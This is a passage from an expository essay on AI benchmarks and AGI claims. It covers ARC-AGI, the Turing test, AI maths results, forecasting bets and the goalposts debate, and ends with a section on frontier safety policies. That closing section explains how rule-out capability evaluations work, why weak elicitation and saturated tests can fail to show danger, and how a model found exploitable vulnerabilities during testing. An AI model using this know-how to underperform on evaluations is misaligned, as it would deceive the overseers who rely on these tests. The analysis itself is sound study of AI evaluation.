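| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 33.2% (GPT-4o) | Disputed; OpenAI dropped it in February 2026 | SWE-bench Pro, DeepSWE, FrontierCode |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 8.0% (o1) | Not yet; top score about 55% | HLE-Diamond |

The saturation dates are approximate because the leading models' scores bunch together gradually. MMLU and MATH lasted about four years and GPQA Diamond about two, although its questions were much harder. But seven famous tests are a small sample, and Humanity's Last Exam has not saturated after almost two years.

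Current leaderboards have largely stopped using these tests. Artificial Analysis's legacy list includes GPQA Diamond, the original Humanity's Last Exam, MATH-500 (a selection of MATH problems) and three of the successors: MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and the 2025 AIME. Of the seven tests in the table, only Humanity's Last Exam has a version in the company's main index.

### Chollet's puzzles

François Chollet, an AI researcher, thought that tests of skill measured the wrong thing, because a developer can make a system skilled by giving it enough training data or built-in knowledge. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, taking into account what a system already knows, how much experience it gets and how hard it is to generalize to the new tasks. If two programs start with the same knowledge and learn to play a new game equally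 well, but one needs ten rounds of practice and the other a million, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

Chollet's benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects and shapes, and no two use the same rule. They are meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles and between them solved every one.

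Machines made slow progress at first. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best entry reached 53.5%, using a model that trained further on each puzzle's examples during the test.

In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, or 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power. ARC Prize (2025), the organization that runs the benchmark, said that ARC-AGI-1 had pinpointed the moment when AI "moved beyond pure memorization". Maginative's *The ARC Prize will Become a Nonprofit that Benchmarks AGI* pointed out that o3 needed a lot of computing power and still fell short of people on tasks that children master quickly. OpenAI had also trained o3 on some of the public puzzles. ARC Prize had published those puzzles for training, but their use made the result a less clear test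 of how o3 handles new problems.

People also disagreed about whether o3 had beaten humans. *Summits and Goalposts* says it had passed the human baseline, but o3's 87.5% is well below the two testers' scores. The enormous computing cost is a more serious objection, because Chollet had defined intelligence as efficiency and the headline score didn't include cost. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model and scored 53% at its medium setting.

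ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with the same format but rules that take several steps to apply. People needed about five minutes per puzzle, up from 30 seconds. Its designers describe it as fully solvable by humans, meaning at least two of the two to ten people who tried each puzzle solved it, so an average person wouldn't necessarily score 100%.

The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%. In December 2026, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that four teams had passed the 85% target and that the winner had reached 91.25%. One high-scoring system used an open model on four modest graphics processors with no internet access. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes how the system's agents wrote and tested a program for each puzzle, and credits its score of 87.22% on the public leaderboard to many design choices. Unlike the o3 result,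 these later results did not depend on a huge computing budget.

Some of the improvement may be specific to these puzzles. The designers suspect that developers trained frontier models on huge numbers of similar puzzles, deliberately or not. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the numbering nor the benchmark. The model therefore knew the format, but this doesn't show how much that knowledge raised its score. A system with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. It is far too small to be a capable general model, so a narrow system can learn to solve at least a third of these puzzles.

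### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and a few possible actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal. To win, it has to experiment, work out the goal and plan how to reach it.

The main score now includes efficiency, which earlier versions left out. For each completed level, the score is (h/a)², where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is a human baseline, roughly the median number of actions among people who finished that level. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. Evaluators stop the AI when it reaches five times the baseline. Later levels count for more than early ones.

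Frontier models were far behind people at launch, but the launch announcement exaggerated the gap by comparing two different measures. It contrasted humans, who could solve all the games, with models, which scored below 1%. A game qualified if at least two of ten people finished it, however many actions they took. Scores also depended on the number of actions, so a person who completed every level with 50% more actions than the baseline would score only 44%. In a five-level game the first level carries a fifteenth of the weight, so a model that finished only the first level of every game, with 3.7 times the baseline number of actions, would score about 0.5%, which was the top score at launch.

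The models' scores also depended on the harness, the software around them. ARC Prize had evidence for its decision not to give models any help designed for its games. A hand-built harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another.

OpenAI raised a different objection in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which was that the official harness discarded a model's reasoning between moves. When OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning and compress the older parts of a long session, the model's scores tripled. Neither setting gives the model advice about the games. The objection was reasonable, because a person playing a game also remembers what they were thinking a minute ago.

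ARC Prize now publishes scores from two setups. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it has saved, and the "provider adapter" also preserves the model's reasoning.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |

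ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The standard harness is useful for comparing companies' models under the same conditions, but the adapter gives a better idea of what each model can do. By that measure, ARC-AGI-3 lasted about six months.

The results come from games that ARC Prize keeps semi-private. In July, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reported a score of about 99% with the team's own harness. That score is weaker evidence because it comes from the public games, which are easier, and because the team reran games with low scores and kept the better result.

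### Did ARC's goal change?

ARC's designers say their goal has always been to measure the gap between AI and human-level general intelligence. They define this intelligence as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The gap is "definitionally a moving target", so each time models improve, the designers look for what people still learn more easily than models do. *Summits and Goalposts* defends the designers because they state in advance which further abilities each version will test.

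Critics say Chollet has moved the goalposts. In 2019 he presented ARC as a measure of a human-like form of general fluid intelligence and a way to compare AI fairly with people. After o3's result, he said that passing ARC-AGI-1 didn't amount to general intelligence. The scoring has also changed, as have the abilities tested, from inferring a rule to exploring and choosing goals.

Both accounts are partly right. The definition has stayed the same, but people who took the first benchmark as a test of general intelligence had reason to expect passing it to count for more. Chollet did give an end point in December 2024, when he wrote that general intelligence will have arrived once nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. That condition is clear, but no single test can show that a system has met it.

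ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, could be a larger change. Faisal says it will test whether a system can create genuinely new ideas. Ordinary people often find that hard too, so unless the tasks are easy for them, the new version will no longer follow the principle shared by the first three, that people should find the tasks easy.

### A language model passes the Turing test

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a controlled version of Turing's game. Each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then chose which was the person. Interrogators who couldn't tell them apart would choose the machine about half the time.

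Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games when its instructions told it to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without that character, they chose it in 36%. They chose ELIZA, a program from 1966, in 23%, which suggests that most interrogators could recognize a simple chatbot.

Unlike Eugene Goostman's result, this one met the standard of the original game, but it changed few minds about machine intelligence. Many researchers had already given up on the test as a measure of intelligence, and Levesque had proposed the Winograd schemas to replace it. By 2025 hundreds of millions of people had also used chatbots for real work and could judge them by how well they did it. Many interrogators relied on small talk, which tests whether a machine sounds like a person more than whether it can reason. Jones and Bergen treat the result mainly as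 evidence that a machine can stand in for a person in a short conversation without anyone noticing.

### From school problems to the Riemann hypothesis

Progress is clearer in mathematics, because anyone who doubts a result can check the proof. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" (2021) said that if current trends continued, making models larger would be an impractical way to achieve strong mathematical reasoning. That year, forecasters commissioned by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt predicted a top score on MATH of about 13% by mid-2022, but the actual top score was about 50%.

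In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 points on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the threshold for a gold medal. They solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limit and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's silver-medal system needed people to translate the problems into formal code and took up to three days on some of them.

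In 2026 models went on to answer questions that no mathematician had answered. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. In October an AI from OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that any method for solving a basic logic puzzle called 3-SAT must take exponentially longer as the puzzle grows. Many results in computer science had relied on it.

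In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge released the proof as code that a computer can check, and TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) called it unreadable to humans. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the community behind Lean, a program that checks proofs, has verified it. The proof settles the conjecture, though mathematicians may still want an explanation they can follow.

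Contamination can't explain this result, because there was no proof to memorize. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who says the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. Yudkowsky is answering the possible objection that AI had been solving only those famous problems that happened to suit it. He adds that a week earlier forecasters had expected a proof in 2035. The result doesn't show how well Claude would have done without Alpöge, whose contribution Mowshowitz treats as a separate question.

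In April, ARC's designers wrote that AI could automate work only where a model had enough knowledge of the field and an exact way to check its answers. They also thought that machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" were still well out of reach. In December, the ARC Prize team acknowledged that frontier AI could exhaustively work through open problems once someone had formalized them, and cited the Riemann proof as an example. This fits their first claim, since a computer can check a formal proof. It may also contradict the second, depending on how original the proof is.

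### Sceptics and open-ended work

Several sceptics now put more weight on tasks whose answers cannot be checked exactly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, and they expect people and organizations to adapt more slowly than the technology improves.

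Narayanan and Kapoor were already arguing in 2025 that institutions would limit the pace of AI's effects, so their position isn't simply a retreat from failed predictions. The evidence for a gap is also good. Models did poorly on METR's tasks that needed judgment, and none met Epoch AI's standard for its employees' work, even as other models were solving famous problems in mathematics.

It is less certain that the gap is growing, because a test on which experts reject every attempt can't show whether models are getting closer to acceptable work. Models are also improving, from a low level, at some work that a program can't grade, such as the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

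Other sceptics have not moved at all. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, maintain that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is mathematically impossible. Their argument has three steps:

1. A system that learns from data can be relied on only if future situations follow the same statistical pattern as its training data.
2. Human intelligence, and the world in which people use it, never settle into such a pattern.
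3. No computer model can therefore reproduce human intelligence in open-ended settings.

The third step doesn't follow from the first two. Even if they are right, they show that nobody can guarantee a model's performance in a changing world, not that it must perform badly. People also have to learn from past experience, and they often cope well with new situations. GPT-6 Astra's success in unfamiliar games is some evidence that a model can too, although those games are far simpler than ordinary life.

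Landgrebe and Smith also dismiss high benchmark scores as a product of contaminated training data. They note that leading models scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro when it appeared, while comparable models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. But the drop doesn't measure contamination, because the newer tasks were longer and harder, as they concede, and OpenAI has since found that about 30% of them were broken. Contamination also can't explain the Riemann proof, which came weeks after their essay appeared in October. The proof doesn't refute their main argument, though, because that argument is about open-ended environments and mathematics has fixed rules.

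### Changing definitions of AGI

People who expect AGI soon have changed their standards too. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AGI was "not a super useful term". Aguilera Briones (2026) observes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that the company kept raising money on the promise of building AGI.

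Others have lowered the bar for calling a system AGI. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* classed the frontier language models of its time as "Emerging AGI", but reserved a higher level, "Competent AGI", for what most people had previously meant by the term. For a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, a system qualifies as "weakly general" AI if it can pass a form of the Turing test, solve Winograd schemas, do well on school mathematics and learn an old video game.

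The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. In a survey that Aguilera Briones cites, the experts' median date was 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for the full automation of human work. Helen Toner, a policy researcher quoted in *Summits and Goalposts*, thinks the term "AGI" was more useful when AI was further away. Today's best systems satisfy some people's definitions and fall well short of others', so it is no longer clear what someone means by "AGI".

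In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors tried to define AGI with a score. *A Definition of AGI* requires a system to match the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult. It tests ten broad abilities, including mathematics, visual processing and long-term memory, taken from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence. Each ability counts for 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

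A published scale makes it easier to notice when someone changes the standard. But weighting the ten abilities equally is a convention, and the total can hide a serious weakness. A system with full marks on nine abilities and none on long-term memory would score 90%, yet it couldn't learn a job from one week to the next. Users of the scale therefore need the ten separate scores as well as the total.

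Aguilera Briones applied several kinds of AGI definition to the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under a definition based on task performance. It did not hold under Hendrycks's or Chollet's definition, and it could not be judged under an economic definition without evidence that AI was replacing workers.

That comparison used evidence from 2024 and 2025, including the 24% competition score on ARC-AGI-2. The winning score is now 91.25%. GPT-6.2 Astra has a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 when run with a provider adapter. ARC Prize still uses Chollet's definition, but it hasn't concluded that AGI has arrived.

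## When is it right to change the test after a machine passes it?

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Slashdot's *'Welcome to the AGI Era,' OpenAI Says As GPT-6 Astra Debuts* (2026). Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known sceptic of generative AI, responded the same day in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He called the model's success on ARC-AGI "great and impressive" but denied that it proved AGI. Each side could accuse the other of moving the goalposts, but people use that phrase for four different acts:

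- correcting a poor proxy: people learn that a machine can pass without the ability the test was meant to show, and stop relying on the test, as Hofstadter did with chess
- raising the bar: people accept the success and ask for something harder, as benchmark designers did when they moved from school mathematics to FrontierMath
- changing the definition: people alter what a word such as "reasoning" means so that the success no longer counts
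- lowering the bar: people weaken the standard until the machine's existing performance meets it, as Ashby did when he praised a program for an elementary geometry proof

Marcus raised the bar by accepting the result and asking how robust the ability was. Brockman's remark is harder to classify. Bauschard (2026) finds in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that the public evidence doesn't yet show that Astra meets the economic standard in OpenAI's charter. But he also points out that Brockman was making a historical claim, that people may someday date the start of an era to this model. Brockman lowered the bar only if he meant that Astra had met the charter's definition.

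### How much a pass should change our minds

Suppose we think there is a 30% chance that a system has some ability. It would pass the test 90% of the time if it had the ability and 10% of the time if it didn't. Out of 1,000 such systems, 300 have the ability and 270 of those pass, while 70 of the other 700 also pass. A system that passes therefore has a 79% chance (270/340) of having the ability.

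Now suppose a shortcut lets systems without the ability pass 60% of the time. Then 420 of the 700 systems without it pass, and the probability that a passing system has the ability is only 270/690, or 39%.

| Chance of passing without the ability | Probability of the ability after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | 5% |
| 60% | 39% | 10% |
| 90% | 30% | 30% |

A critic who finds a real shortcut has good reason to discount a pass, and others can check the finding. The flawed sentences in the Winograd collection offered such a shortcut, and anyone could check that they might explain the early scores but not the later ones.

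A critic who says only that the machine "doesn't really understand" gives others nothing to check. To dismiss the result completely, the critic has to assume that systems without the tested ability would pass as often as systems with it, which is the point in dispute. If that were true, failing the test wouldn't be evidence either, so the critic couldn't cite machines' earlier failures against them.

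Taking failures more seriously than passes can still be consistent. With the 60% shortcut, a pass raises the probability by 9 points and a failure lowers it by 20. But five passes on tests with this weakness would raise the probability from 30% to 76% if the shortcuts are unrelated. If one shortcut, such as having seen the answers in training, works on all five tests, the five passes may provide little more evidence than one.

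Once critics have named a shortcut, they can also remove it and test the machine again. If the probability was 39% before the new test, and the test has the original 10% false-pass rate, a pass raises the probability to 85% and a fail lowers it to 7%.

*Summits and Goalposts* draws a similar standard from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who distinguished progressive research programmes from degenerating ones. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, Newtonian astronomers proposed an unseen planet, calculated where it should be, and found Neptune. Ptolemaic astronomers added epicycles that fitted the known motions but predicted nothing new. By this standard, a critic who changes the test should also say what the machine will fail at next, and why.

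Marcus suspected that Astra would have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world, and when Epoch AI ran trials that autumn, no model met its standard for employees' work. This was a fairly safe prediction, because earlier models had shown the same weakness.

### Would the objection discount a person?

One way to check an objection for bias is to apply it to a person who passed the same test. "It had seen the answers" is a fair objection because it would also discount a student's result. "It had practised on thousands of old problems" would disqualify many Olympiad medallists, who prepare the same way. "It is only computation" is like saying of a person "it is only neurons firing", which would discount everything people do.

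Critics can reply that a test valid for people need not be valid for machines. Exams for people measure the abilities in which candidates differ, and examiners assume the rest. A law exam, for example, doesn't test whether a candidate will remember a new client the following week. GPT-5 could pass demanding exams but scored zero for storing new long-term memories on Hendrycks's scale. So an objection that applies only to machines may be right, but critics need evidence that machines lack something that people who pass can be assumed to have.

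Critics also can't be expected to list every requirement in advance, because people may not notice one until a machine fails to meet it. *Summits and Goalposts* gives the example of a student who knew some friends only through online messages. Thinking about AI companions made the student realize that these friendships had included an unstated expectation that the friends would meet if one of them travelled nearby.

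The strongest argument against changing the test is that nothing can meet or miss a standard with no fixed content. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that current AI already has general intelligence, and they regard doubts that shift to a new demand after each success as dogma. They propose increasingly demanding levels of evidence instead of one decisive test. In Erika Johnson's summary for the University of California, the first level is adequate conversation, the second includes Olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the third requires revolutionary discoveries. Chen, Belkin and colleagues judge that leading language models meet the first two levels, and they don't require the third because few humans could meet it.

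This approach treats each pass as adding to the evidence, but one shortcut may explain several passes. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects instead that the argument moves from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if the terms were interchangeable. A reader could accept that models have general intelligence and still deny that they meet a definition of AGI based on economic work.

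Forecasters and the public also lose information when people dismiss every success. When MATH appeared in 2021, at least one person told its creators that it was pointless because models were so far from solving it. Anyone who now says that MATH never measured much may be right, but the prediction that models were far from solving it was still wrong, and people who rely on such predictions need to know that. A sceptic can avoid this by recording the success before explaining why it isn't enough.

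### The MATH forecasts

Written predictions make such records possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* recounts that critics in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries already complained that scientists could always adjust a hypothesis to fit the data. Metaculus gives the same reason for deciding in advance how to score forecasters. Once the results are in, someone can usually find a scoring method that favours the outcome they want.

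Jacob Steinhardt's 2021 forecasting contest shows the value and limits of this practice. Professional forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks for the end of June in each of the next four years, with $5,000 in prizes per question. For June 2022 they expected 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU, but the actual scores were 50.3% and about 68%. They expected MATH to reach only about 52% by 2025. Steinhardt had written that he thought even that forecast was too optimistic, so he later had to admit that he was wrong too.

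Google published the 50.3% result on the day the forecasts came due. If it had waited a day, the official score would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked too optimistic instead of far too pessimistic. A fixed deadline stops people from choosing a convenient date afterwards, but a single deadline can give a misleading picture of progress.

The rules also had to define what counted as a score on MATH. A version of GPT-4 that could run code reached 84.3% in August 2023, but the best eligible score at the end of June was 69.6%. One reader found nothing in the text of a related Metaculus question that excluded such systems. The restriction was in a comment from early 2022, which ruled out calculators. The rule was sensible, because a model that can run code can solve some of the problems by trying a thousand possible answers. It also passes the consistency test, because the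 contests that many of the problems come from ban calculators for people too.

Forecasts improved after the first surprise. In Steinhardt's forecast for 2023, the actual MATH score fell at the 41st percentile and the MMLU score at the 66th. The community forecast for *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021) was 95%, and the final result was 94.8%. That match is less impressive because the question stayed open until January 1, 2025, when the answer was nearly known. Epoch AI found that forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, though forecasters underestimated Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, by 20 points.

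An analysis from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy suggests that whether people forecast too high or too low depends on what they are forecasting. In a Metaculus tournament with prize money, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in measures based on research publications. A forecaster who is too cautious about test scores may therefore be too optimistic about other signs of progress.

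### Betting on an Olympiad gold medal

In November 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky said at least 16%, and Christiano said less than 8%. They also worked out how much credit each should get for being right. Yudkowsky would gain one bit if it happened, because he had given it twice the probability that Christiano had (log₂(16/8) = 1). If it didn't happen, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit (log₂(92/84) = 0.13). Christiano later added that people might reasonably change their minds by less than this, since neither of them had studied the question closely.

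AI systems reached the gold threshold in July 2025, but readers of the original exchange disagreed about whether the first announcement met the exact terms. Before the contest, a commenter on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* had avoided this problem by promising to concede or claim victory depending on whether there was a credible public announcement that an AI built before July 15 had solved enough of the 2025 problems.

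Even a clear result may add little to what was already known. Epoch AI argued that the gold medal showed nothing new about what models could do, because they were already close to that level. In May, Google had announced that a model had solved a medium-hard problem from the US Olympiad. The bet therefore recorded when a model reached a particular threshold, but most of the relevant ability may have come earlier.

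Christiano had been more confident about a different prediction, that an AI had less than a 4% chance of solving the contest's hardest problem by 2025. That year, all the systems failed the sixth problem, which is usually the hardest. In 2026 several systems got perfect scores, according to a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026). So he was wrong about the medal and probably right about the hardest problem, but only by about seven months.

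Small differences in the rules can produce very different odds. Traders on the Manifold market *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* noticed that the odds of gold were 70% on their market and 30% on real-money markets. One trader guessed that the real-money markets required an open-source system. A reader who saw only the two percentages might have concluded that experts strongly disagreed about AI.

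Good rules can also exclude a shortcut in advance. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* reproduces a longer list of milestones, in which an Olympiad gold counts only if it is clear that the questions weren't in the training set. A sceptic who wins on that condition can't fairly be accused of inventing the objection afterwards.

### Marcus's list of tasks

Marcus has repeatedly tried to bet on his doubts about AI. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged Musk over the future of AI in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. In December 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027.

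Ordinary adults might manage four of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film or learning a new video game. Two require expert skill, one in legal writing and the other in programming. The last four are at the limit of human ability: writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and translating published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Even if AI can do the other six, Brundage needs it to do two of these four.

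Brundage accepted 10:1 odds, $20,000 against $2,000, which make sense as a wager only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 91%. Early on, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance. Both men promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so they mainly risk their reputations.

Marcus and Brundage deliberately left room for judgment. A panel they both accept will decide whether each task was technically feasible with modest resources, for instance $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks, even if nobody has built a system for it. They also changed the proof task after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. It now requires success on 20 out of 20 papers and covers only proofs that rely on results already in computer-readable libraries. This made the task easier, but they made the change openly, with a reason,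 and three years before the deadline.

The panel may still face hard decisions. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 score is evidence that it can learn new games, and ARC Prize spent only about $26,000 on the lower-scoring standard run. But those games are small, and the task covers "almost any new video game". The Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved in November 2026, is also a hard case. The rules require a "paradigm-shifting" scientific discovery with little or no human involvement, and mathematics has no Nobel Prize. The panel would have to decide whether a mathematical proof counts and how much Alpöge contributed.

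Clearer rules would reduce these disputes, but they might also favour AI. In an August post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, METR's Cotra scored her ten predictions for 2026 and found that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. She had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and she thinks such tasks are also easier for AI. One prediction failed "in spirit" when AI proved new theorems, but its wording left the outcome ambiguous because it required a publishable paper, and some people doubted that a model could explain its proof well enough.

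### Metaculus's "weakly general" AI

Metaculus has asked since January 2020 when the first "weakly general" AI will appear. The rules, reprinted in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), require a single system that can:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd challenge, such as WinoGrande
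- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play

Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four conditions as met. He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd challenge and GPT-4 with the SAT, and said only the Atari game remained. This count is too generous under the written rules, because it combines three systems when the question requires one. A good SAT score alone also doesn't show that a model saw fewer than ten exams in training.

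The limit on SAT exams was a reasonable attempt to prevent memorization, and the rule allowed training on other mathematics problems. But developers now train models on vast collections of public text and have little reason to remove old exams for the sake of a forecasting question. A model could therefore be far better at mathematics than the rule demands and still not qualify. The Atari rule may instead be too lenient, because it doesn't specify whether a model may have read walkthroughs of the game. That omission hardly mattered for game-playing programs that couldn't read.

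The order in which machines passed the tests was also surprising. A LessWrong post, *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), predicted that the Turing test would be the hardest of the four because it was the only one with an opponent trying to expose the machine. By Mollick's count, machines passed it while still failing the test based on a 1980s video game.

The median Metaculus forecast for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) has moved later even as models have improved. It was October 2025 when traders opened a related market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*. It was October 2027 in a copy of the question from about the end of October 2025, and June 2028 in mid-2026. Between late October 2025 and mid-2026, the median for a separate question about "general" AI, a more demanding milestone, moved four months earlier, from June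 2033 to February 2033. If forecasters had become more pessimistic about AI overall, both medians should have moved later. They probably now doubt that anyone will run a qualifying test on a qualifying system.

The question leaves some room for judgment. A credible statement by developers that a system meets the criteria can resolve it, and the question's author and two AI experts he chooses can settle a dispute by majority vote. They could decide that a model has met the purpose of the SAT rule despite its training data. That might be sensible, but anyone who had bet on the literal rules could fairly object that the author had moved the goalposts.

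## How do safety policies use capability tests, and what happens when the tests run out?

An AI developer that changes a threshold in its safety policy may change which safeguards it has to build before it releases a model. This can matter more than a change to the rules of a forecasting question, which makes some people lose a bet.

A scaling policy is a developer's written plan for strengthening its safeguards as its models become more capable. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of a dozen companies. A typical policy has four parts:

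- a danger, such as large-scale cyberattacks
- a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the danger becomes serious
- tests that stand in for the ability, since letting a model attack real systems would itself do harm
- safeguards that the developer needs once a model reaches the threshold

### The policies in force in December 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as the latest version in December. One of its thresholds covers AI that could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" what big teams of leading researchers do. For now Anthropic applies this only to research on AI itself, and counts the threshold as met in either of two cases:

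- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and the automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause.

Doubling the speed means getting two years of progress in one. Suppose computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double speed, the yearly gain would be 81-fold (9 × 9).

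OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and OpenAI has been rewriting it since August 2026. It has two levels of threshold, High and Critical. OpenAI won't deploy a model that reaches a High threshold until the risks are "sufficiently minimized", and at a Critical threshold it also requires safeguards during development. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step".

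Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, also has two tiers. Google DeepMind (2025) reserves its Critical Capability Levels for threats that "warrant the most rigorous governance and mitigation strategies". Tracked Capability Levels come earlier and lead to a proportionate assessment and response.

Some of these thresholds are easier to test for than others. Evaluators can watch a model break into a well-protected practice system, but they can't observe a doubling of AI progress by testing one model, because that depends on what a whole company achieves over months. Anthropic doesn't name the tests it will use to decide whether a model has crossed its thresholds, and says it can't yet specify them in detail.

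### Ruling a danger out

Developers often use tests to argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The tasks in these rule-out evaluations are usually easier than the dangerous activity itself. For example, a model that can't fix a small bug in a training program can't run an AI laboratory, but if it can fix the bug, evaluators still don't know whether it could run one.

A model's failure on a capability test is reassuring only if the evaluators tried hard to make it succeed. A model that solves a task in 10% of single attempts will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts about 65% of the time, and an attacker may well try ten times. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or prompting the model to reason step by step. It thought it was unlikely to have substantially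 underestimated its models. Only seven of the policies in METR's comparison covered elicitation.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. A model with the ability would pass an easier test 95% of the time, and one without it would pass 20% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops to 0.7%. But if weak elicitation would let a model with the ability pass only half the time, the chance drops only to 6.5%.

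Now suppose models improve until those without the dangerous ability also pass 95% of the time. A pass then leaves the chance that the model has the ability at 10%, where it started. The developer can no longer use the saturated test to show that the model is safe, though a pass doesn't show that it is dangerous either.

A pass can be strong evidence of danger when the test closely resembles the dangerous task. GPT-6 Astra found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities during its evaluation, so OpenAI didn't have to infer the ability from an easier task. In September 2026, Astra became the first model OpenAI placed at a Critical level.

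### Automated AI research

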